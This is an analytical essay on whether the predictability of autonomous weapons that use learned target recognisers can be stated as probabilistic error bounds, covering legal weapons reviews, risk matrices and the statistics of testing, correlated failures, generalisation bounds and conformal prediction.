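# Stating the predictability of learned weapons as probabilities instead of specified behaviour

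## What it means to call a weapon predictable

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that the usual definition already covers landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radars. Most autonomous weapons have run on simple rules that engineers wrote. A learned weapon instead selects or engages its targets using a function produced by training on data, such as one that recognises vehicles in camera images.

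A weapon is predictable to the extent that one can say beforehand what it will do, and with what effects, in given circumstances. This matters to armed forces and lawyers because a commander has legal duties towards civilians, which are hard to meet without foreseeing what will follow from switching the weapon on. One can predict some of what a rule-based weapon will do by reading its rules. A learned weapon has no such rules to read, so some propose expressing its predictability as a probability. Others object that a probability is the wrong kind of answer, or that nobody can establish one for wartime conditions.

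### Written rules and learned behaviour

A loitering munition is a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. One that hunts radars compares incoming radio signals with a stored signature of one type of enemy radar. If a signal matches, the munition dives at the source and explodes; if not, it keeps circling. That rule describes nearly all of its targeting, and it is an example of specified behaviour, meaning a written statement of what the weapon must do for each kind of input. Engineers can play recorded signals into the munition's receiver on a workbench and compare each response with the rule. Any departure is a defect. The rule may still be a poor one (a harmless transmitter might share the signature), but it is clear what the weapon should do with a given signal.

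No one can write the equivalent rule for pictures of vehicles. To a computer, an image is a large array of numbers that stand for pixels, and no known formula separates every array showing a tank from every array showing a tractor. So developers collect images, label them, and let a training algorithm adjust a neural network until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. In use, the network gives each new image a score for each category, and the weapon can attack when the score for "military vehicle" passes a threshold. The network may have learned something other than what its developers intended. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, gives the example of an algorithm trained on pictures of cats on chairs. The algorithm might recognise cats only when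 they are on chairs, or might mistake a picture containing a chair for a picture of a cat.

The word "unpredictable" can mislead, because once training stops, an ordinary image recogniser is a fixed calculation that always gives the same output for the same image. But without running it, people cannot work out what it will do with an image unlike those they have tried. Some systems keep learning after release, which changes the calculation, but Lundgren and Wood think such a weapon almost certainly could not pass the testing that armed forces must do before fielding it. The practical question is therefore about weapons whose training ends before launch.

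Their developers do have a written requirement, such as "attack military vehicles and nothing else", but it states a goal without specifying how the weapon must respond to each input. Testers can show the recogniser labelled images, or real vehicles on a range, and count how often it mislabels them. The ICRC adds that testers cannot try every input and cannot even know what share of the possible outputs they have covered. Any assessment is therefore an estimate, and "one can speak only in terms of probability". The ICRC meant this as a warning, but people who favour statistical statements can accept the same premise and ask how good they can make the estimate.

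### Predictability and reliability

The ICRC distinguishes reliability from predictability, which are often confused in debate. Reliability is how consistently a weapon works as intended, measured by how often it fails. Predictability is knowledge of how the weapon will function in any given circumstances of use, including its effects. The ICRC uses the term in a broad sense, for knowing the outcome of activating the weapon in a particular situation, and in a narrow sense, for knowing the process by which the weapon carries out its task.

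An anti-personnel landmine can be very reliable and highly predictable in the narrow sense, yet highly unpredictable in the broad sense. It goes off whenever enough weight presses on it, and everyone knows how it works, but the person who lays it does not know who will step on it or when. The ICRC links the indiscriminate harm that mines have done in most places to this kind of unpredictability. The treaty ban of 1997 followed that harm.

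The anti-radar munition is similar. Even if it detects its signature every time and attacks nothing else, its user does not know which radar it will strike, where or when, or whether there will be civilians next to it. Specified behaviour therefore makes a weapon predictable in the narrow sense but leaves much unpredictable in the broad sense. A learned recogniser is less predictable in the narrow sense too, because its users do not know in any useful detail how it tells one vehicle from another.

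On these definitions, an error rate seems to measure reliability. It bears on predictability only when it is tied to particular circumstances, because both properties depend on the surroundings as well as the weapon, on how the two interact and on how complex the task is. The ICRC notes that a system which behaves predictably in one environment may stop doing so in another, and it suggests limiting the task, the area, the environment and the time for which the weapon operates. These limits do not provide a numerical measure of predictability. According to UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, the United Nations disarmament research institute's notice about its own study, there was still too little clarity about how to measure or enforce a threshold of predictability.

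### The parts of a probabilistic bound

The same accuracy figure can describe weapons that behave very differently. Suppose a manufacturer calls a vehicle recogniser "95% accurate" after testing it on 950 civilian and 50 military vehicles. A recogniser that labelled every vehicle civilian would earn that score, since its only errors would be the 50 military vehicles it missed, but a weapon using it would never attack. A recogniser that identified all 50 military vehicles but also mistook 50 civilian vehicles for military ones would earn the same score, and half of the weapon's attacks would fall on civilians.

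A probabilistic bound is a statement that a named error occurs at no more than a given rate, with a given confidence, under defined operating conditions. Consider a hypothetical loitering munition that uses a camera to find and attack military vehicles. Its maker claims, with 95% confidence, that it attacks no more than 1% of the civilian vehicles it sees. The claim covers use by day, in summer, over the farmland and country roads of one region, from a set range of heights, against listed types of military vehicle, and with no enemy attempt at deception.

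| Part | The munition's claim | What "95% accurate" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Error counted | Attacking a civilian vehicle | Whether errors are wrongful attacks or missed targets |
| Counted per | Civilian vehicle seen | Whether the base is images, vehicles, attacks or missions |
| Rate | At most 1% | Whether 95% is a guaranteed minimum or one test's score |
| Confidence level | 95% | Everything; no level appears |
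| Operating conditions | Region, season, light, height, targets, no deception | Everything |
| Evidence | Test records the maker must supply | How many vehicles, which ones, and who chose them |

The choice of which error to bound needs care. A false engagement is any attack by the weapon on a person or object that is not a lawful target, which covers more than attacks on civilian vehicles. A military ambulance is not a lawful target either, but the munition could hit any number of them without exceeding a bound that counts only civilian vehicles. The ICRC explains that making a recogniser less likely to report an object reduces false alarms but increases missed objects. A munition that never attacks would meet the 1% ceiling, so a buyer would want a second figure for how many military vehicles it finds.

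The unit used to count errors matters because a small error rate per vehicle can become a large one per mission. Assume the munition wrongly attacks exactly 1% of civilian vehicles, that its errors are independent of one another, and that it meets no military vehicle first. If it passes over 20 civilian vehicles, the chance that it attacks one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If it passes over 200, the chance is about 87%. In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, since a recogniser that mistakes one model of van for an armoured car will probably do so again. The rate per vehicle seen also depends on how sightings are counted. A camera may film the same van in hundreds of frames, and counting each frame as a separate success would make the error rate look far better than it is.

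The share of attacks that are false engagements also depends on the mix of traffic. Suppose munitions of this type correctly attack 90% of the military vehicles they see and wrongly attack 1% of the civilian ones, the most the bound allows. If half of all vehicles are military, about 1% of attacks are false engagements. If one vehicle in a hundred is military, more than half are, because out of every 1,000 vehicles the munitions attack roughly ten civilian and nine military ones. The recogniser's error rates are the same in both cases.

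The rate in a bound is a ceiling on the true error rate. If testers see errors on exactly 1% of the civilian vehicles in a trial, 1% is their best single estimate, but the true rate could easily be somewhat higher, so they have to set the ceiling above 1%. The confidence level describes how reliable the method of setting the ceiling is. If the testers repeated the trial many times with fresh vehicles, a method with 95% confidence would produce a ceiling at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. This does not mean that the munition is right 95% of the time, and it is unrelated to the scores that a recogniser attaches to single images. The ICRC asks what it would mean for predictability if a self-driving car's software labelled something "94% pedestrian". The score alone is little help in predicting what the software will get right. Testers would have to find out whether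 objects with that score turn out to be pedestrians 94 times in 100.

That leaves the operating conditions and the evidence, which have to match. The usual method is representative testing, in which testers draw cases in the same proportions as the weapon will meet them in use. For the munition, tests must include civilian vehicles of the kinds, in the numbers and against the backgrounds it will meet, and somebody has to know these before the war begins.

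Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of situations in which a system was tested and the mix in which it is used. It occurs, for example, if the munition's testers filmed summer traffic and its users launch it over snow, or over roads full of refugees on tractors. Accuracy estimates often rest on the assumption that there is no such shift, and the ICRC warns that the data behind them may not represent what a system encounters "in the wild". In war, an opponent also has strong reason to cause the shift on purpose.

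### Who has to judge the claim

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a legal review of new weapons before they are used. A party to the treaty that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other rule of international law that applies to that state. The review can end in a ban or, more often, in conditions on use. It concerns the weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every possible misuse, according to the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006). More than 170 states are bound by the treaty, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to carry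 out reviews. The United States and Israel are not parties but carry out reviews as a matter of national policy.

Article 36 prescribes no procedure, so the reviewers differ between countries. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, describe a Belgian commission of six permanent members, including a military doctor, and a steering group in the German defence ministry that asks for a statement of each weapon's reliability. In the United States, authorised attorneys review the weapons their own branch of the armed forces wants to buy. In Britain, serving military lawyers conduct the reviews and two of them sign each one, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016). Few of these people are statisticians, but they are used to figures. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, note that reviews of traditional weapons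 draw on tests of accuracy or error rate. They worry that the performance of AI can drop when operating conditions differ from those in the training data.

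## Proposals to define predictability as a probability, and the objections

In April 2016, diplomats from 94 states met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The ethicist Wendell Wallach gave expert evidence. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wallach (2016) argued that only the laws of physics are absolutely predictable, and that everything else has degrees of predictability, "which in theory can be represented as a probability". On this account, a weapon is predictable if it behaves as people anticipated, within the limits of its task, and so produces the intended result.

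That definition conflates the probability that a weapon does what its makers intended, which is a success rate, with the probability that it does what people expected, which measures how good their forecasts are. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, treat predictability as how well someone can foresee a system's behaviour, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) also distinguishes predictability from reliability, because failing could itself be predictable. For example, a munition that always attacked tractors towing trailers would have a lower success rate, but anyone who knew about the fault could foresee what it would do on a road full of such tractors.

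Wallach's testimony ended by calling for a broad prohibition, and it did not offer the probability as a way to get weapons approved. Every corrected bug and every new feature can change how a system behaves, so each requires another round of testing, and Wallach thought no military could afford that for systems under constant upgrade. Wallach's later article, *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, nevertheless asked for "empirical tools" to determine the risk of each type of weapon and whether it exceeds acceptable levels. It added that weapons would be hard to compare with soldiers. Researchers can compare deaths caused by self-driving cars and by human drivers, but similar figures for accidents in combat would be hard to collect and less convincing.

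The ICRC had similar doubts in 2019. It gave the example of a car's software labelling something "89% stop sign", and asked whether the figure must be 99.9% and how anyone could be certain of having reached 99.9% when the figure is only ever an estimate. The required figure depends on what people will tolerate. Being certain of having reached it is a statistical problem, which the confidence level in a probabilistic bound at least addresses.

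Most later calls for a metric have not proposed one. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2020) asked what level of predictability is appropriate for an AI weapon in a given use and how to assure it. The study's recommendations include standardised metrics to grade predictability, according to the summary *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*. UNIDIR (2021) then held an event for diplomats on what "sufficient" predictability would be and how to measure it. In *Artificial Intelligence and War*, Kuntz urged the Pentagon to develop tools for measuring the errors of its algorithms. In the full text, republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), Kuntz reports no indication that the department has metrics of this kind across its branches.

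### A threshold built from likelihood and severity

*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, contains the most detailed procedure. It adapts a method that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for climate risks. Assessors consider the hazard (for a loitering munition, its warhead and how well it recognises targets), who and what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and the available responses, such as a time limit or a remote shutdown. From these they judge how severe a harm would be and how likely it is, then look up the combination in a matrix. The matrix below is an illustration, which the paper presents as a starting point.

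| Severity of harm | Likelihood 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

Rating severity and likelihood separately has an advantage over multiplying them, which Wallach says is how people often quantify risk. A 1-in-100 chance of killing one person and a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a hundred have the same product, though a government might well tolerate one and not the other. But the likelihood bands are so wide that a 1% chance of major harm and a 19% chance both count as "low", and a carefully tested bound would not change the result.

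The result also depends on the unit of counting. If any attack on a civilian vehicle counts as a major harm, the munition with the 1% error rate poses a low risk per vehicle and on a flight over 20 civilian vehicles (an 18% chance of such an attack), but an extreme risk on a flight over 200 (87%). A regulator using the matrix would therefore first have to specify whether "likelihood" means per vehicle, per flight or per war.

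Blanchard and colleagues do account for how much the assessors know, which an error rate alone leaves out. They grade the evidence behind each probability as strong, medium or weak, and treat weak evidence as raising the risk. In their example, mistaken targeting in the lowest probability band, if backed by weak evidence, could carry the same risk as an event in the next band up backed by strong evidence. For a serious harm in the matrix above, that would move the weapon from "negligible" to "high". The grade serves part of the purpose of a confidence level, but it is less precise because it rests on expert judgement about data, assumptions and models. That judgement can also take in doubts that no sampling formula covers, such as whether the test range resembled the conditions of the war.

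Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of militaries, civilian populations and humanitarian organisations to decide how much of the risk measured by the matrix to accept. The forum would weigh what the weapon threatens against what it is for, using a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. It would score how far the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and multiply that score by the principle's general importance. It would then divide the result by the benefit to a competing interest, such as national security, multiplied by that interest's importance. If the forum scored the interference at 4 and the military benefit at 2, and held the two principles equally important, the ratio would be 2. A higher ratio means less tolerance for the weapon. Depending on the ratio, the weapon would be broadly acceptable, acceptable under conditions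 or unacceptable.

The paper gives no real scores, because there is no agreement on acceptable risk and any numbers could look arbitrary. It also acknowledges that it is hard to say who makes up the global community whose tolerance should count. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, likewise observe that global efforts to govern AI have not produced agreement on risk tolerances, and they argue that the public should deliberate on acceptable levels of harm. Some would reject the weighing altogether. Wallach holds that a violation of the laws of war must override any calculation of benefits, which rules out weighing the protection of civilians against deterrence.

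### Reliable for whom, and where

Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that no weapon has a single level of reliability, in reply to the common criticism that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to use lawfully. A rifle may rarely jam in a laboratory, jam more often in a temperate forest, and more often still in a tropical forest, swamp or sandy desert. A sandstorm can make a dependable weapon unreliable within the hour. The user matters too, because a trained marine clears sand out of the breech and a novice may not. Reliability should therefore be judged for a particular task and user. The same is true of predictability, since a dog's owner can foresee behaviour that surprises a stranger.

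This is a good argument against a figure like "95% accurate", but it does not rule out a bound with defined operating conditions. The maker could give a rate for each environment and include the crew's training among the conditions. A harder problem is that nobody knows beforehand which features of a scene will affect a learned recogniser, whereas soldiers know that sand jams rifles and so know to test for it. Snow is an obvious candidate, but a particular colour of tarpaulin might matter just as much.

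Wood also considers missiles that home in on the strongest radio source in their field of view and cannot distinguish civilian transmitters from military ones. If such a missile hits a civilian transmitter, Wood blames whoever fired it where civilians were transmitting, because the missile did what one should have expected. This mistake is easy to avoid because the missile's targeting rule is known. Wood rightly notes that opaque agents such as combat dogs can still be reliable, but reliability alone does not give a commander a rule for where not to use the weapon. An engineer who can explain precisely what a complicated machine will do may be able to say little about which civilian vehicle a neural network will misidentify.

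### How often, but not when or against whom

One objection is that an error rate measures reliability rather than predictability, because it shows how often a weapon makes mistakes but not when it will make them or who the victims will be. Two recognisers could each wrongly attack 1% of a region's civilian vehicles, but one might err at random while the other attacks every tractor towing a trailer and no other civilian vehicle. If ten munitions with each recogniser were sent over ten farm depots, each with 20 such tractors and no military vehicles, about two of those that err at random would attack something, compared with all ten of the others. Over a motorway with no tractors, the munitions with the tractor fault would attack no civilian vehicles.

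Both recognisers have the same regional rate. If the mix of traffic holds, that rate gives a fair estimate of the total number of false engagements over thousands of flights, though it does not show which flights will have them. That may be enough for an official deciding whether to buy the munition, but a commander about to launch one over a farming valley needs to know how the recogniser handles tractors. The objection therefore holds for a single attack but is too sweeping about the long run.

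*Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, separates uncertainty about whether a weapon identifies its targets correctly from uncertainty about when and where it attacks. As with the anti-radar munition, the user would not know the time or place of a strike even if recognition were perfect, and the strike may come hours or days after activation and miles from the launch point. A bound can reduce this second uncertainty only if its operating conditions limit flight time and area.

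### The comparison with shells and bombs

Defenders of statistical statements can reply that armed forces already describe ordinary munitions this way. The usual measure is circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the rounds fall. Gunners plan with this figure even though they cannot tell where the next shell will land. If a gun's circular error probable is 10 metres, and its misses follow a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction, about one round in 16 lands more than 20 metres from the aim point and about one in 500 lands more than 30 metres from it. Since armed forces accept probabilities for shells, it would be odd to reject a statement about a recogniser merely because it is a probability.

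But a shell's misses centre on an aim point that a person has chosen and become rarer with distance from it, so a planner can draw circles on a map and see whether a school lies inside them. A recogniser's errors have no such centre. They may fall on one kind of innocent object wherever it appears, even if a person would see little resemblance to a target. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a demonstration in October 2020 in which a sensor company's executive boasted that an algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Few planners would have expected that error, though one demonstration cannot establish an error rate.

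Circular error probable describes how closely rounds land to a point that someone has already judged lawful, and does not cover the chance that the judgement was wrong. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), critics' core objection to autonomous weapons is that they will not reliably distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. A fair comparison would set the recogniser's errors beside those of the people and intelligence used to choose artillery targets, but as Wallach pointed out, such figures are hard to obtain.

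If an artillery battery misjudges the wind, all its shells drift the same way, so shells and learned munitions differ partly in degree. But an observer can see where the shells land and correct the next salvo. When every munition carries the same software, they all share its faults, and correcting a fault requires someone to notice that the wrecks are all of one kind and then retrain the network. The Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* considers a reliability standard acceptable for classifiers that identify enemy vehicles, because operators can in principle verify an identification and retrain the model if it was wrong. That reasoning suits a classifier that advises a human, but when a munition attacks on its own identification, operators can check it only after the strike.

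### Harm from weapons that work as intended

Some doubt that predictability deserves so much attention. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, prepared for a panel at an international Red Cross conference, Conroy (2024) argues that what counts as predictable enough is likely to depend on who is deciding and on their military objectives, and that concentrating on predictability "is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes". Conroy says that, arguably, people meticulously planned some of the most shocking AI-enabled harms to civilians in current conflicts, and the AI "did exactly as asked".

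The point is sound but limited. A weapon with a very low error rate will still attack civilians if a commander has wrongly defined them as targets. But Conroy does not count how much harm comes from deliberate choices and how much from machine error, and past wars may be a poor guide to weapons that pick their own targets in large numbers. Conroy also accepts that systems based on machine learning can be very unreliable, and wants better weapons reviews and test measures that reflect the laws of war. The argument shows that predictability is not enough to protect civilians, not that it is unnecessary. Blanchard and colleagues make the complementary point that a highly unpredictable system might be acceptable under certain conditions if its actual impact is negligible.

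### What better wording can fix

The maker could deal with much of the tractor problem by committing to a 1% ceiling for each kind of civilian vehicle, such as cars, vans, buses and tractors with trailers, instead of a single 1% ceiling for all of them. The recogniser with the tractor fault would then fail, even though it meets the pooled ceiling. The maker could also state the worst figure among all the conditions tested. If the ceiling is 0.5% for vans by day, 3% for tractors by day and 6% for tractors at dusk, a commander who does not know what will be on the road can plan on 6%.

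The bound can account for severity in the same way, with a lower ceiling for a bus than for a car because a mistaken attack on a bus may kill forty people. Military ambulances and other protected objects can have separate ceilings. To address Wood's concern about users, the bound also needs the condition that the crew has had specified training and that the tests used crews with the same training.

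None of this helps with a kind of object that nobody thought to list, because the worst case in a bound is only the worst that somebody tested. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, expects AI weapons to share the reliability problems of self-driving cars, including latent failure modes (faults that stay hidden until particular circumstances trigger them). Better wording also cannot settle how many mistaken deaths are tolerable, stop a commander from misusing an accurate weapon, or satisfy people who object to delegating the decision to kill. Wallach proposes the principle that "only moral agents should make life and death decisions about humans", which even a weapon that made no errors would breach.

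The possible improvements also require a great deal of testing. Five kinds of vehicle, four seasons and three kinds of light make 60 combinations. Each combination needs enough vehicles, filmed or driven in those conditions, to support a separate ceiling, and testers often have the fewest examples of the rarest combinations.

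## Statistical theory: what tests can guarantee when conditions stay the same

A separate upper limit on the error rate for tractors at dusk is useful only if testers have run enough trials with tractors at dusk. They can use probability theory to calculate exactly how many trials are enough, provided that each trial is an independent draw from the same mix of vehicles that the munition will meet in use. The mix in war is rarely the same as in testing, so the calculated number is a minimum.

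### Runs of trials without an error

Suppose the munition wrongly attacks a fraction p of the civilian vehicles it sees. It spares any one vehicle with probability 1 − p, and it spares n vehicles in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want a run so long that a munition with too high an error rate would be unlikely to get through it. For 95% confidence, (1 − p)ⁿ must be at most 0.05, and taking logarithms gives the length of the failure-free test:

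n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a ceiling of 1%, the formula gives 298.07, so the weapon must encounter 299 civilian vehicles in testing without wrongly attacking any. A ceiling of 0.1% requires 2,995 vehicles, and a ceiling of 0.01% requires 29,956. The required number is close to 3/p, where p is the ceiling, so cutting the ceiling to a tenth makes the test about ten times as long.

The assessor chooses the confidence level. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study of self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes settle for 50% when they test components. At that level, 69 clean trials would support the 1% ceiling, while 99% confidence would take 459. None of these levels is the probability that this munition meets its ceiling. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that to get that probability, an assessor also has to state how likely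 various error rates seemed before the test.

A munition can meet the ceiling and still fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the ceiling, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 299 vehicles. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. The maker therefore needs a recogniser with an error rate several times lower than the claimed ceiling, or a longer test that allows some errors.

| Wrongful attacks seen | Ceiling after 299 trials | Trials needed for a 1% ceiling |
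|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

Testers must fix the number of trials beforehand. If they can restart the test after every failure, a munition with a true error rate of 1% has about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts. The same thing happens, but is harder to notice, when developers train 14 recognisers and submit them one at a time until one passes.

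The 60 combinations of vehicle, season and light would need 60 × 299 = 17,940 clean trials for a 1% ceiling in each. Each ceiling would still carry a 5% risk of being too low, so as many as three of the 60 could be expected to be too low. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, testers can divide the 5% equally among the 60. Each combination then needs 706 clean trials, which makes 42,360 in total.

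### Why trials are seldom independent

Few testers can find 42,360 separate vehicles, but a camera can produce that many pictures in half an hour. Suppose testers have 30 video clips of 100 frames each, and the recogniser makes no mistakes on the 3,000 frames. Consecutive frames show the same van from nearly the same angle, so they are far from independent and don't support the 0.1% ceiling on the error rate that 3,000 independent frames would.

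Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per clip and ρ is the correlation between errors within a clip. The correlation is 0 if the result for one frame doesn't help predict the others, and 1 if all the frames in a clip succeed or fail together. With 100 frames per clip and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. Dividing the 3,000 frames by 50.5 leaves about 59 effective trials, which can't support a ceiling lower than about 5%.

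Longer clips would barely help. With 10,000 frames per clip instead of 100, the effective number of trials rises only from 59 to 60, because that number cannot exceed the number of clips divided by ρ. The testers need more clips, showing different vehicles on different days, because thirty clips of the same six vans may provide little more information than six trials.

The correction also depends on ρ, which testers cannot estimate if the recogniser made no errors, because there are no errors to correlate. They must then take ρ from earlier trials or guess it. For the same film, the ceiling would be about 1.1% at ρ = 0.1 and 9.5% at ρ = 1. The design effect was devised for averages, so using it in the failure-free formula is an approximation. Counting each vehicle once, however many frames it appears in, is cruder but easier to defend.

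Some statisticians have looked for bounds that do not assume independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concerns the least confidence an assessor should have in a bound after a given number of test runs. It still treats the software as a black box and requires randomly generated test cases, so an hour of footage of one conveniently chosen van would not meet its requirements.

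### One model in many weapons

All munitions that carry copies of the same model share its faults. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (NASA, 1993), Butler and Finelli point out that software does not wear out as hardware does. Its faults are there from the start, and failures look random only because the inputs vary. Flying 300 munitions with the same network past one tractor therefore gives 300 tests of the engines and cameras but closer to one test of the recogniser.

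Copying the same learned software into many weapons doesn't change the average number of errors, but it can greatly widen the spread. Suppose 1,000 munitions each see one civilian vehicle and each has a 1% chance of attacking it, so that the expected number of wrongful attacks is ten. If the errors are independent, the total will usually fall between 4 and 17. If the vehicles are all vans of one model, seen in the same way, then in the extreme case the munitions all make the same decision, with a 99% chance of no attacks and a 1% chance of a thousand. A government that can tolerate ten scattered mistakes may not be able to tolerate a 1% chance of a thousand at once.

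The same dependence weakens any scheme in which munitions check one another. If three recognisers each independently misidentify 1% of civilian vehicles as targets, and an attack requires two of them to agree, the error rate falls to about 0.03%. But three copies of one network, given images of the same vehicle from the same side, would still err about 1% of the time.

Using several different networks helps less than it would if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails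 on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too. The same reasoning applies to recognisers, since a half-hidden tractor may be hard for every network that a manufacturer could buy.

### Generalisation bounds

The failure-free test does not take account of how the recogniser was trained, but learning theory tries to. During training, developers can measure how often a network mislabels the training images. This training error can understate the error rate on new images, because a large network can memorise images without learning anything that applies to new ones. A generalisation bound guarantees, with a stated confidence, that the error rate on new images from the same source is no more than the training error plus a margin.

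A simple version shows where the margin comes from. For one function chosen before anyone looked at the data, the chance that its true error rate exceeds its rate on n independent images by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). Training, however, picks the best-looking of many possible functions, and one of them may look good by luck. If there are N candidates, the chance that any of them is that misleading is at most N times as large. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for the margin gives:

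ε = √[(ln N + ln 20) / 2n]

With 100,000 images and a single function, the margin is about 0.4 percentage points. A modest network with ten million adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 320 million possible versions, which raises the margin to about 3,300 percentage points. That bound is true but useless, because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about a trillion images.

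This calculation gives too loose a bound for real networks, because training never comes near most of those possibilities. Tighter bounds account for how far training moved the network from its starting point, or how much an engineer can compress it without losing much accuracy. Some of these bounds fall below 100%, but they are usually still well above the error rate measured on fresh images.

In 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean published a study of neural networks, with a system that finds the runway in camera images as the main example. They treated a limit on the gap between performance in development and in operation as one part of the case for approval, alongside control of the training data and monitoring in flight. EASA's later guidance asks applicants for quantified guarantees of generalisation. This is a sensible request, but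 it does not make the available bounds any tighter.

A test on images the developers have never used is usually better for a weapon buyer. The network is already fixed, so the bound doesn't have to account for a search over N functions, and the failure-free formula gives an even tighter bound when errors are rare. If the developers use the test images to choose between networks, the bound must account for that search again. If they pick the best of 100 candidates on one test set, an error-free test needs 757 vehicles instead of 299 to support the 1% ceiling with 95% confidence. A buyer would therefore do better to keep the test images away from the maker.

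### Conformal prediction

A recogniser that must always choose one label will sometimes make a bad guess. Conformal prediction lets it return a set of labels instead, and controls how often that set omits the true label.

1. The developers train the network, then set aside, say, 999 labelled images that played no part in training and come from the same mix as future ones.
2. For each of these calibration images, they compute a misfit: one minus the score that the network gave to the correct label.
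3. They sort the 999 misfits from smallest to largest and take the 900th as the threshold. (For a coverage of 1 − α with n images, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.)
4. When a new image arrives, the software works out the misfit that each possible label would have, and keeps every label at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7. If the network scores a vehicle 0.6 for "military" and 0.4 for "civilian", the misfits are 0.4 and 0.6, and both labels stay in the set. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, only "military" stays. The maker could allow the munition to attack only in the second case.

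If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its true misfit is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore lands at or below the 900th calibration misfit at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor network, but such a network reaches 90% coverage by returning both labels so often that the munition hardly ever attacks.

"90% coverage" is an average over many calibration sets and many new images. It does not mean that the set for a particular van has a 90% chance of containing the right label, or that 90% of the vehicles whose set contains only "military" are military. Coverage can also be much lower for some kinds of vehicle. If 95% of vehicles are ordinary ones with 94% coverage, and 5% are tractors with trailers with 14% coverage, the average is still 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the sets for tractors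 with trailers omit the right label 86% of the time.

Developers can partly fix this by calibrating each group separately, if they know the groups beforehand and have enough examples. Mathematicians have proved that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case unless it returns sets too large to be useful.

Separate calibration also shows how the method relates to the failure-free test. Suppose the developers calibrate on 99 civilian vehicles alone and set the threshold at the largest misfit among them. A hundredth civilian vehicle has a 1% chance of exceeding that threshold, and the munition could attack it only if it did. This 1% is an average over possible calibration sets, so the true error rate for the set the developers drew may be higher. The chance that it exceeds 1% is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developers need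 299 vehicles, the same number as in the failure-free test.

What conformal prediction adds is a principled way of holding fire. It does not make evidence cheaper.

### The limits on testing for rare failures

Decades before anyone proposed learned weapons, engineers had found that demonstrating a very low failure rate takes a very long test without failures. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for flight computers. They calculated that testing one copy would take about 1.1 million years, on average, to produce a single failure, and that testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

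Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by calculating what can be predicted from a failure-free run. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the assessor began with no opinion about its reliability, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often appear first. In their data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

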